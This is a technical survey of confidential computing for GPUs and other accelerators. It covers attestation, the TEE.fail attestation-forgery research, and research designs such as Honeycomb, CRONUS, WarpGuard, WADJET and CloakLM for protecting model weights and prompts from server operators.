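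Yin and Wang had their B300s for a limited time and ran most tests once, so small differences in their results mean little. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main eight-GPU test five times in each of two sessions. The studies suggest that an operator can serve a model with a performance loss of only 1 to 3 per cent, but that switching on confidential mode without changing anything else can lose ten times as much in bad cases. Faster hardware alone won't fix this. The same software lost about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300, because the faster GPU shortened its own work but not the crossings.

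### Other accelerators

A 2026 survey compares 51 designs for TEEs on accelerators. Like the earlier survey of driver isolation, it is titled *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge". One of the designs is ITX, published in 2023 for Graphcore's IPU, a processor built for machine learning.

ITX puts the encryption engine, the attestation hardware and the security controller on the accelerator's own board. It doesn't need a TEE on the CPU, because a driver can allocate memory and pass blocks of data along without reading them. The weights can stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator's board, whereas in NVIDIA's design a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP can expose them before they reach the GPU. However, an ordinary CPU beside the IPU can't safely process unencrypted data, so tasks such as turning a prompt into tokens have to run on the accelerator or on the customer's own machine.

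Phones and many laptops need a different approach because their GPU and CPU share one memory. StrongBox, a 2022 design for Arm chips, uses TrustZone, the Arm feature that divides a chip into a normal and a secure world. A small monitor with the highest privilege on the CPU controls access to the GPU's data, so StrongBox needs no new hardware. But its TrustZone filter can protect only a limited number of memory regions, each at least 32 KB, while page tables work in units of 4 KB. According to the survey, designs without memory encryption can't resist physical attacks, and it lists no encryption engine for StrongBox.

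Most of these designs are still research, and only 12 of the 51 have public source code. According to the survey, 43 support just one type of accelerator, so a machine with both a GPU and an NPU would usually need two separate designs, each with its own trusted parts.

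## What attestation proves

A tenant who rents a confidential VM with a GPU can't see the hardware. A dishonest provider could run the work on an ordinary server, read everything, and still return correct answers. Attestation is meant to rule this out before the tenant sends anything secret. The hardware signs a report that identifies itself and the firmware or software it loaded, and a program called a verifier checks the report. Typically, the tenant uploads the model's weights in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only if the check succeeds.

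A valid signature is only part of the case for releasing the key. The tenant relies on six premises:

1. The signing key is secret, so nobody else could have signed the report.
2. The device is genuine: its manufacturer made it and issued it with that key.
3. The firmware and software listed in the report are good.
4. The report is fresh, not a recording of an old one.
5. The device that signed the report is the one that will do the tenant's work.
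6. Whatever the device had loaded when it signed is what still runs.

A verifier can largely determine by computation whether the device is genuine, whether its firmware matches a known version and whether the report is fresh. It can't detect whether someone has copied the signing key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cautiously concludes that if the checks pass, there is evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE."

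### How a verifier checks a GPU's report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the fuses of each GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at startup from the fused secret and hashes of certain firmware. If someone alters that firmware, the GPU derives a different attestation key.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the key, and the GPU signs it with the fused key. The device identity certificate, signed by NVIDIA's provisioning authority, shows that the fused key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. The next three are a provisioner certificate, a certificate for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two certificates, and the kernel driver supplies the other three.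 A hostile driver could supply a false chain that ends in its own root, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses a local copy of NVIDIA's. It then checks each signature and queries an NVIDIA server to determine whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The verifier also sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026), so a replayed older report would contain the wrong number.

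The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the firmware in the card's flash memory. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the expected hashes for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

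A match with the expected hashes doesn't rule out flaws in the firmware, and neither does a valid signature. NVIDIA publishes those hashes, issues the certificates and runs the revocation service, so the check doesn't help a tenant who distrusts NVIDIA.

The measurements can also miss code that runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example on the CPU side. When a virtual machine (VM) starts, the host passes it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML used such programs to read and write a confidential VM's private memory. According to the post, Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so a tenant can't tell whether they are the ones Google intended.

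### Joining the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

The CPU produces its own report, which Intel's TDX calls a quote. It contains hashes of what the confidential VM loaded at startup. A small protected program on the host, the quoting enclave, signs the quote with an attestation key. A second key, unique to the server, certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key.

A valid quote and a valid GPU report don't prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. EnclaveX, the system that Schambach and colleagues built for TDX and an NVIDIA H200, connects them through the VM's own software:

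1. The tenant writes a policy that lists the acceptable measurements, and sends it to a key service that runs in a TEE and has passed attestation itself.
2. The confidential VM starts. Its measurements cover the operating system and a special kernel module.
3. The module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU.
4. The key service checks the evidence from the VM and the GPU against the policy, and gives the module a signing key.
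5. The module hashes the machine learning application and signs the hash. If the hash fits the policy, the key service releases the decryption keys to the application.

The separate check on the application protects against the cluster's administrator. With Kubernetes, an administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM, where anyone could read keys that belonged to the VM as a whole. EnclaveX gives the keys only to the measured application and stops the VM's kernel from dumping memory.

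The whole procedure took about 1.18 seconds, including 0.015 seconds for the check on the application. It would take longer in practice, because the test's verifier ran on the same host and already had Intel's certificates. The test also didn't demonstrate the complete chain of evidence. The server was a pre-production model whose quotes Intel's library couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped that check. They also skipped the H200 measurements that their verifier didn't recognise, and installed the module's signing key by hand.

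Other designs tie the evidence together in the quote. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the VM puts the GPU's report in a TDX quote field whose contents the VM chooses. The field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it would have to contain a hash of the report.

In both designs, the tenant trusts the link to the GPU because the quote shows that approved software set up that link. Intel's documentation for its attestation service likewise states that trust in the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE.

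### TEE.fail: equal data, equal ciphertext

In October 2025, a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that recovered the key that a server's quotes depend on. The attack exploited how server CPUs encrypt memory.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes a number from 0 to 3 to the same place in memory, and the CPU encrypts each number as a letter. A deterministic cipher always turns the same number into the same letter. If the cipher also takes in a counter that goes up with each write, the letter for a given number keeps changing.

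| Write | Number | Deterministic cipher | Cipher with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | K | K |
| 2 | 0 | Q | T |
| 3 | 3 | T | F |
| 4 | 2 | K | Q |

An observer who sees K, Q, T, K can tell that the first and last numbers are equal without knowing the encryption key. If the observer also knows what the program wrote earlier, they can start a dictionary in which K means 2 and Q means 0, and use it to read later secrets. If they see K, T, F, Q instead, there are no repeated letters to match.

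Intel's and AMD's server CPUs use deterministic memory encryption. The cipher takes in the memory address, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses, but it always encrypts the same way at the same address. An earlier Intel design for PCs avoided this weakness by using counters, but it could protect only 512 MB, compared with 1 TB for the server version. Counters take up memory and the CPU has to fetch and check them, which adds heavy overhead when the protected memory is so large. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend of designers accepting weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead.

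Server memory sits on separate modules, so the encrypted data crosses connections that a person at the machine can tap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a tapping device that cost under $1,000 using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The researchers used the device to recover the Intel-certified key of a fully patched server that Intel's verification rated as up to date. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a machine's operator has.

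Anyone with this key can sign a quote containing any claims they like. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and a forged quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a probe on the memory bus can still read the encrypted data. Using such a probe, they recovered signing keys from an encryption library inside a confidential VM. This breaks the VM's secrecy, but they don't report recovering AMD's attestation key.

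### A genuine GPU in another computer

The researchers defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the checks for NVIDIA confidential computing while running two applications with no TEE protection. One application hosted notebooks for writing and running code, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both relied on dstack, software from Phala Network for running containers in confidential VMs.

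A real GPU with the right firmware and confidential mode switched on had signed the borrowed report, and every fact in it was true. But the CPU's quote falsely attested that approved software in a confidential VM was using that GPU. A tenant who relied on the quote would send prompts to an ordinary machine whose operator could read them.

Nonces don't prevent this deception, because an attacker can forward the verifier's nonce to the distant GPU and return its answer. Putting the GPU's report inside the quote doesn't help if the attacker can forge the quote. A GPU could sign a statement identifying the session key it agreed with its partner, but only the CPU's evidence could show that the partner was a confidential VM, so the GPU's part of the argument can't be stronger than the CPU's.

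Binding does help when the CPU's key is still secret, because it stops a provider from swapping in another GPU's report. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a May 2026 draft by Kostal, Yeluri and other engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for the result of such a combined check. It covers a TDX virtual machine with one or more GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One field records whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, although tenants are expected to release secrets only when the verifier has established the binding.

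The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink, so it doesn't cover the usual way of running large models on several GPUs.

A tenant also has to be sure that the attested machine is the one at the other end of the network connection. Attested TLS combines attestation with the usual encryption for web traffic, and researchers at TU Dresden found a flaw in how it ties the evidence to a connection (CVE-2026-33697). Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw doesn't affect the hardware and recommends finishing attestation before sending any secrets. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software designed that way.

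### The people who can reach the server

Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by restating that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, which changes a CPU's internal instructions. The affected processors, which include the Xeon 6 series, will therefore stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

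Some designs built on these CPUs assume more protection than the CPU makers promise. Schambach and colleagues published EnclaveX eight months after TEE.fail, with a threat model that includes an attacker who probes memory. Their server had Xeon 6 processors, so TDX doesn't provide the protection they assume.

Defenders of current practice point to access controls in large data centres. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and argues that it would be hard to install a probe there without leaving traces. This is a good argument for tenants of large cloud providers, but it requires them to rely on the provider's guards, and confidential computing was supposed to protect them even from the provider. Confidential computing is still useful against administrators who have only remote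 access, because they can't use a memory probe.

The reply also works only if the tenant knows where the server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Ars Technica, "We don't know where the hardware is" (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). Before TEE.fail, some blockchain networks accepted any machine with a valid attestation quote. Chuang and colleagues report that such projects have since moved towards checking a machine's location, and some are adding lists of approved CPUs.

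Cloud providers offer some evidence of location, but Rezabek and colleagues (2026) describe it as partial and specific to each provider. Microsoft issues signed statements for virtual machines on Azure. Google signs certificates for its virtual machines' simulated security chips, but Ritual's engineer reports finding no Google signature that ties a TDX quote to Google's buildings. Someone could start Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's cloud.

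Intel's main change since the attack is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out the format, and Intel has released open-source tools to create and check the endorsements. Each quote already contains an identifier for the server. The verifier compares it with the identifier in the endorsement, and a match shows who owns the machine.

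Requiring a cloud provider's endorsement would stop an attacker who buys a server to extract its key, since no provider would have endorsed that server. An insider could still extract a key from an endorsed server. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. An owner can reset a server to give it a new identifier, but has to suspect a theft first. An endorsement also identifies the owner but contains no information about how well the owner guards the building.

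Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, has people inspect servers and vouch for who controls them. The provider doesn't have to sign anything, but a person has to verify each CPU, which would be impractical for a large cloud.

### What still runs after loading

Kostal and colleagues note that a combined attestation result reflects the security state only at the time the verifier collected the evidence. A new report would reveal that the provider had since restarted the GPU with different firmware but, like a signature check at startup, it wouldn't reveal an attack on code that is already running.

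Control-flow attestation tries to fill this gap by reporting the path a program takes while it runs. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extended it from CPUs to GPUs. (Santos-Grueiro's tool of the same name is a separate system.)

The verifier starts with a map of every permitted path through the CPU program and each GPU program. The system inserts code into these programs to log each block of instructions they enter. GPU threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can log for the whole group. If the threads take different branches, each subgroup logs its own path. The verifier then checks the logs for any step that isn't on the map.

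For each launch of a GPU program, the system also records the program, the number of threads it used, and the point in the CPU program that started it. In the paper's example, a robot has several approved models, and an attacker replaces the obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports no obstacle. Each program is genuine and follows a permitted path, but the verifier can detect the swap because the policy doesn't allow that model at that launch point.

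In a test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, the system detected a version of the attack by Guo and colleagues that overwrites a return address, because the hijacked function returned to a place that the map didn't allow. The team had added an unused call to the attacker's target function so that the logging would cover that function. They argue that the design also detects altered programs, swapped programs and changed thread counts, but they didn't test these attacks. The prototype only prints a list of launches for a person to inspect, and it collects the CPU's log without checking it.

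Logging slows programs down a great deal. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the normal one.

| Workload | Logging every block | Logging only function entries |
|---|---|---|
| Eight image models | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a set of GPU benchmarks | 2.4 to 128 times, mean 39.3 | 1.2 to 113 times, mean 26.7 |

The paper calls the overheads moderate, which is fair for some robots, since the ResNet-50 image classifier still handled 82 images per second with function-level logging. But a provider that rents out expensive GPUs could hardly accept even the lower overheads. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so hardware support could reduce it. Some CPUs have tracing hardware that adds less than 5 per cent overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

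WarpGuard also trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, so by itself it doesn't protect against a hostile operator. The log sits in GPU memory that the monitored program can write to, so an attacker who takes over the program might erase the evidence before the CPU collects it. Sending the log more often gives the attacker less time to do this but doesn't rule it out. WarpGuard can't cover code that a framework such as PyTorch generates while running, because no map of that code exists in advance. Attacks that change only data inside the GPU, such as a model's weights, are also out of scope.

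The prototype identifies GPU programs by a fast 64-bit hash that isn't designed to withstand deliberate forgery. The paper describes this hash in one place as covering only each instruction's position and operation code, and in another as covering every byte. If the narrower description is right, an attacker could change a number inside an instruction without changing the hash.

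## What a protective layer across all the processors would need

A machine learning job usually depends on several protections. CPU page tables cover one part of the job, GPU page tables cover another, the IOMMU covers the traffic between them, and attestation covers the firmware underneath. Different companies wrote the rules for each, and several attacks worked because one protection relied on another that had already failed.

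A protective layer across all the processors would enforce a single policy on every processor, memory and link that a job uses. For a rented model server, the policy might let one named program on one CPU and one GPU read the weights over encrypted links until the rental ends. Each component would need its own version of that policy: entries in the CPU's and GPU's page tables, entries in the IOMMU's table, and encryption keys for the links.

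These versions have to change together. If the CPU's page table drops a buffer but the GPU still holds an old translation for it, the GPU could keep writing to that memory after another tenant has received it. Setting the permissions correctly at the start of a job therefore isn't enough.

No established product does all this. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi surveyed confidential computing for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps, in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026). They judged several of the hardware mechanisms mature enough for targeted use, but found no widely established framework that combines them end to end. They also warn that a boundary around the model doesn't automatically cover the memory services, tools and links it uses.

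### Eight requirements from known failures

The layer has to check every access in a place that the job's software can't change or bypass. The IOMMU does this only when it is on and translating addresses. Checking accesses one at a time may not be enough, because a program can combine permitted writes into a command that nobody approved.

Host software should treat everything a device can write as untrusted input. NVIDIA's driver didn't, which is how GPUBreach gained root access despite a working IOMMU.

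The protective layer would need to clear memory before another program can use it. LeftoverLocals showed that without this, one program can read data left behind by another when both end normally. The layer would also need to clear memory after a crash, because a crashed program cannot clear its own.

Tenants need separate shares of any resource they could use to time one another. This includes the queues inside drivers, as PAGE404 showed, not just the caches and memory controllers that a GPU's designers chose to divide.

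Page tables have to withstand bit flips, because a memory management unit uses a corrupted entry just as it would a correct one. Links have to hide the contents of messages, and also hide their sizes, order and timing or at least make these less informative.

The evidence a tenant receives has to describe the hardware that will run the tenant's job. TEE.fail combined a genuine report about a distant GPU with a forged one about the local CPU, and the pair passed verification. Someone also has to be able to repair the layer and withdraw trust from parts of it, because every layer so far has needed both repairs and withdrawals of trust.

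| Requirement | Existing mechanism | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every access checked | CPU and GPU page tables, the IOMMU | Some traffic between devices bypasses the IOMMU; few systems judge a whole job |
| Device-written data never trusted | Copying a message before checking it; memory-safe languages | Drivers in use still read some values unchecked |
| Memory cleared at handover | Operating systems clear host memory; NVIDIA's confidential mode wipes freed GPU memory | No stated promise in ordinary GPU sharing; management controllers need separate cleaning |
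| Shared resources partitioned | MIG, or separate devices | Last-level TLB, migration counters, driver queues, host memory controllers |
| Page tables protected against faults | ECC | Three flips in one block can pass unnoticed; entries carry no cryptographic code |
| Links protected with their metadata | Encrypted staging buffers, PCIe and NVLink encryption | Sizes and timing stay visible |
| Evidence bound to the job | Nonces, GPU evidence checked together with the CPU's | Fails if the CPU's signing key leaks; seldom covers individual pieces of work |
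| Updates and revocation | Signed firmware, version fuses, revocation servers | Updates interrupt jobs; tenants can't check all of the provider's versions |

### Where to enforce the policy

An operating system or hypervisor already manages every device in the machine, so it is the obvious place for a single policy. It works with accelerators that customers already own, and its developers can fix mistakes with an update. *SoK*, the survey of 51 trusted execution designs for accelerators, found that designs controlled from the CPU side mostly reuse isolation features that CPUs already have.

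The operating system can't observe most of what happens inside an accelerator. The machine's operator also controls the operating system, so a tenant who wants protection from the operator can't rely on that software for enforcement. Researchers have therefore moved the checks into a small monitor that the CPU's hardware protects from the operating system.

The alternative is to put the checks in each device. Only the accelerator handles every access to its own memory, so only it can check them all. The host also can't switch off a check built into a chip. NVIDIA's confidential mode works this way.

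Each maker builds its own hardware protection, with its own firmware, keys and certificates, and customers have to buy new hardware to get it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that most clouds still rely on older accelerators without such protection. Of the 51 designs in *SoK*, 42 also rely on a trusted execution environment on the CPU, and so inherit its flaws.

A provider can avoid much of the problem by giving each tenant whole machines. No neighbour can then hammer the tenant's memory or time its cache accesses, and nobody has to design new hardware. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter version called HETEE, which separates tenants physically. It keeps ordinary GPUs in secure boxes, and tamper-resistant servers reach them through a central controller.

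Reserving an accelerator for one tenant doesn't keep out the operator, though, and it wastes capacity. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which accelerators reserved this way were often only about 10 per cent busy. In the paper's own tests, letting several protected programs share a GPU raised its throughput by up to 63.4 per cent.

A workable layer would probably combine all of these approaches. Devices would check accesses to their own memory, and a small protected monitor on the CPU would hold the job's policy and collect the evidence. Tenants with the most to lose would still need whole machines to themselves, because neither the devices nor the monitor would stop every timing leak.

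### Checking GPU programs before they run

Honeycomb shows that a monitor can restrict which memory a GPU program uses without modifying the GPU. Before a program runs, a validator works out every address the program could use, and rejects the program if any might lie outside its permitted memory. The validator reads the compiled program, so tenants don't have to trust the compiler.

The paper's example is a program that fills an array. It runs 128 groups of 256 threads, or 32,768 threads in total, and each thread writes one 4-byte number. Thread *n*, counting from 0, writes at the address *base* + 4*n*, so the program writes 131,072 bytes starting at *base*. If *base* is at least that far below the top of the program's private region, no thread can write past the end. Honeycomb checks *base* and the number of threads once, at launch, so the program can run at full speed with no checks inside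 it.

This method suits matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's running time and uses memory in a regular pattern. It can't handle a program that reads a number from memory and uses it as a position in an array, since the number could be anything. Developers have to add a check to such a program themselves, and they also have to rewrite any jump whose destination the program calculates as it runs.

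The validator's proofs hold only if nobody changes the program, its inputs or the GPU's page tables afterwards. Honeycomb uses two monitors to prevent such changes. One runs inside each tenant's confidential virtual machine (VM) and launches only validated programs. The other runs beneath a separate VM that contains the GPU driver, and stops the driver from mapping one tenant's private memory for another. Tenants therefore don't have to trust the driver or the operating system. The trusted software has about 83,000 lines of code, compared with 1.5 million in the parts of Linux and AMD's driver that it replaces.

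Modelling how the driver should behave also turned up five bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which its developers have since fixed.

Mai and colleagues built a prototype for AMD's RX 6900 XT and ran 23 applications on it. The applications ran anywhere from 11 per cent faster than normal, thanks to a simpler driver, to 27 per cent slower. The language model BERT ran 2 per cent slower, and training a small GPT model did not slow measurably. Validating all of the GPT model's GPU programs took 0.16 seconds. Copies between CPU and GPU slowed much more, because one CPU core had to encrypt them. The round-trip rate peaked at 2.2 gigabytes per second, against 10.6 without encryption.

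Honeycomb also lets programs that must be protected from each other exchange data quickly. Under most designs, such programs have to encrypt the data and pass it through the host's memory. Honeycomb proves in advance that neither program can tamper with the exchange buffer, so trusted code can copy the data unencrypted inside the GPU. An image-processing job split between two protected programs took 0.68 milliseconds per frame this way, compared with 18.6 milliseconds through the host.

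The weakest assumption is that the GPU's memory can be trusted. The paper's justification is that modern GPUs usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, but the RX 6900 XT has GDDR6 chips on the board. The paper also leaves Rowhammer to other research. A single bit flip in a page table could defeat the whole scheme, because the validator proves facts about virtual addresses and the flip would change which physical memory those addresses map to.

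The prototype was also incomplete, because the team had not yet turned on memory encryption for the virtual machine that holds the driver. Making PyTorch load the validated programs proved harder than validating them, and the team ended up changing the software underneath PyTorch instead.

### A separate operating system for each device

Honeycomb covers one GPU, while CRONUS was designed for servers with several kinds of accelerator. If a single trusted operating system managed all of them, it would have to contain every device's driver, and a flaw in the NPU's driver could expose work on the GPU, even for tenants who never use the NPU.

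CRONUS divides the trusted side of an Arm processor into partitions, each with one device, a small operating system and that device's driver. It also divides an application into enclaves that each use one kind of processor. Someone who runs a job on the CPU and a GPU has to trust the CPU and GPU partitions and the software that separates them, but not the NPU or its driver.

The enclaves send each other requests through protected shared memory. Waiting for an answer each time would be slow, so the CPU's enclave keeps sending requests and waits only when it needs a result. With this method, standard GPU benchmarks took at most 7.1 per cent longer than without protection, and NPU operations slowed by less than 2 per cent.

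The way CRONUS handles a crash shows what it takes to change a policy on several components at once. Suppose the GPU's partition fails while the CPU's enclave is sending it private data:

1. The partition manager removes the page-table entries through which other partitions share memory with the failed one. It also removes the matching entries from Arm's version of the IOMMU.
2. It clears the GPU and the shared memory.
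3. It starts a new operating system in the partition.
4. If the CPU's enclave tries to use the old shared memory, the access fails, and the enclave learns that its partner has gone.

If the manager started the new system before removing the entries, the CPU's enclave could send secrets to a hostile replacement without detecting the change. If the manager skipped the clearing, the replacement could read any data the old enclave had left behind. Recovery takes hundreds of milliseconds, whereas restarting the whole server takes minutes and stops everyone's work.

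Attestation in CRONUS also applies to the whole job. The tenant supplies a manifest, a file that lists the devices the job will use and the hashes of each device's software. The signed report covers the small operating systems, the enclaves, the accelerators' keys and how the hardware is connected. An enclave created partway through the job must match what the tenant has already approved.

These results are encouraging, but none comes from a real chip with the necessary Arm feature, which no commercial processor had in 2022. Jiang and colleagues tested the security functions on Arm's simulator and measured performance on an emulated Arm processor, with real NVIDIA RTX 2080 GPUs and a simulated NPU. The RTX 2080 doesn't support MIG, so only virtual addresses kept tenants apart inside the GPU. The design also doesn't address timing attacks, physical attacks or denial of service.

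Only eight of the 51 designs in *SoK* cover accelerators in general. They include CRONUS and three designs from CPU makers: Intel's TDX Connect, AMD's SEV-TIO and a similar extension from Arm. *SoK* lists XpuTEE, a 2025 design, as a system for GPUs on Intel machines, although its name suggests a wider range. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) addresses clouds with many kinds of accelerator. Koshiba, Gust and colleagues (2023) propose "virtual TEEs", which a tenant could assemble from any mix of components in a data centre.

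### Approving a whole job

Honeycomb and CRONUS both rely on protected software on the CPU. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) moves one decision, whether an accelerator may start a particular job, into hardware.

The design is for chips that combine a processor with an FPGA, which the customer configures as an accelerator. The processor starts a job by writing to the accelerator's registers one at a time. The first writes give the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the next give the sizes of the matrices, and the last sets a start bit. A check on each write can confirm that someone approved it, but not that the writes belong together.

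El-Hadedy tested this gap in a software model by joining the first part of one approved job to the rest of another. With a check on each write, the accelerator started an unapproved job in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. In the other 3,000, the combined job happened to match an approved one. Requiring the writes to carry consecutive numbers stopped the unapproved jobs from starting, but only after some of the values had reached the registers.

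WADJET approves and releases each job as a unit:

1. A separate board, called the authority, encrypts the job's 12 register writes and adds a sequence number and an authentication tag.
2. The processor passes the sealed job to a gate, a circuit in the FPGA that is its only route to the accelerator's registers.
3. The gate decrypts the job and holds all of it back while it checks the tag. It also checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
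4. The gate records the number as used, and only then writes the registers, with the start bit last.

The gate records the number before the writes because an error partway through them might otherwise leave the approval valid for a second attempt.

The test workload was a language model with 30 layers, which needs 210 jobs per run. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. A formal proof extends the result to every possible sequence of inputs, provided the cipher circuit works correctly. Submitting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which added 0.5 to 1.4 per cent to the accelerator's running time. These figures exclude the time the authority needs to seal and deliver a job.

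On the chip used in the tests, software on the processor can normally remove the gate by resetting the FPGA or loading a different circuit into it. A product would have to prevent ordinary software from using those controls, which the prototype doesn't do. The gate also checks only the address the accelerator will read its weights from, not the weights themselves, so an attacker who replaced the weights at an approved address would make a properly authorised job produce a wrong result.

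Other designs fill that second gap with more overhead. ccAI, the design by Wang and colleagues for older accelerators, puts a controller between the host and the accelerator to encrypt and check every PCIe packet. In El-Hadedy's comparison, ccAI slows work by 0.05 to 5.67 per cent but needs more than 40 times as much FPGA logic as WADJET. ccAI forwards each packet as soon as that packet passes the checks, so it doesn't hold back a whole job. ccAI and WADJET would work well together.

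El-Hadedy didn't test the approach on a GPU, where it would be harder to apply. A busy GPU receives many small commands, and asking another machine to approve each one would take too long. It might make sense to approve CUDA graphs instead, since each one bundles many commands.

### Making stolen memory harder to use

All these designs try to stop an attacker from reading GPU memory, and most offer little protection if they fail. CloakLM assumes that someone will obtain the raw bytes, perhaps by tapping the PCIe link or copying the memory from another host, and tries to make them hard to turn back into a model.

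Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in layer order. CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages around the GPU's memory. The GPU's page tables still give the program an orderly view, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills idle time on the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

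For Llama 3.1 8B, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges stored in unbroken stretches from 91 to 2 per cent. The researchers then attacked their own system, assuming the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to test against. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB with it.

Replies were no slower in normal operation. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte of weights, and scattering the pages took roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU. The software also has to pause if it later rearranges the pages.

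The attack result depends heavily on how the attacker reassembles the model's pages. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can go in 32! orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, far too many to try. But if an attacker could tell which page follows which from the numbers in them alone, there would be only 32 × 31 = 992 ordered pairs to compare. The paper doesn't test such an attack. Stealing a fine-tuned version of a public model would be even easier, since most of its pages might closely resemble the published ones.

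A full copy of an NVIDIA GPU's memory might also reveal how the model's data is laid out, because the GPU stores its page tables there. CloakLM's threat model excludes attackers who can read those tables, but that exclusion might be hard to guarantee in practice. The dummy traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes, which is a short delay when a served model may stay in memory for weeks.

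Jain and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they aim to make attacks harder, not to guarantee secrecy. CloakLM's overhead is low enough to make it worth using on GPUs that have no confidential mode. It doesn't replace encryption or access control, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the host.

### One model on two makers' GPUs

Suppose a company rents a server to run an 80-layer model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. The weights take up 140 GB, so the model doesn't fit on one GPU. The first 40 layers run on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, and the last 40 run on another maker's GPU that has no such mode. The server's Intel CPU runs a confidential VM, which prepares the prompts and passes data between the two GPUs.

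A user's prompt arrives over an encrypted connection. The VM turns the prompt into tokens, encrypts them and sends them to the H100. For each token, the H100 computes its 40 layers and returns an encrypted list of 8,192 numbers (16 KB). So far the machine's operator has seen only the sizes and timing of messages.

The second GPU can't decrypt those numbers, so the VM has to pass them unencrypted through a buffer that the host can also read. The operator can also copy the second half of the weights, all 70 GB, as the VM loads them. The last layer runs on the second GPU, so the operator can read every reply.

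| Requirement | Confidential VM and H100 | Second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Every access checked | Yes for memory, but not for whole jobs | The GPU's page tables don't keep out the host |
| Device-written data never trusted | Depends on the driver inside the VM | Depends on its driver |
| Memory cleared at handover | Yes, when the VM frees GPU memory | Depends on the provider |
| Shared resources partitioned | No co-tenant on the GPU; host memory controllers shared | The same |
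| Page tables protected against faults | ECC; nobody has reported Rowhammer flips on an H100 | Depends on its memory |
| Links protected with their metadata | Contents only | No |
| Evidence bound to the job | Yes, while the CPU's signing key stays secret | None from a protected mode |
| Updates and revocation | Yes, but the provider installs some of them | The same |

The H100's attestation report remains true throughout, but it covers only the H100 and its firmware, so the tenant would be wrong to take it as evidence about the whole server. Jain and colleagues similarly point out that a single machine without confidential computing is enough to break a cluster's end-to-end protection.

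Rearranging the layers would help a little. If the H100 ran the first 20 and the last 20, the operator would no longer see replies directly. But the numbers passing through the second GPU would still depend on the prompt, and the operator could still copy half the weights.

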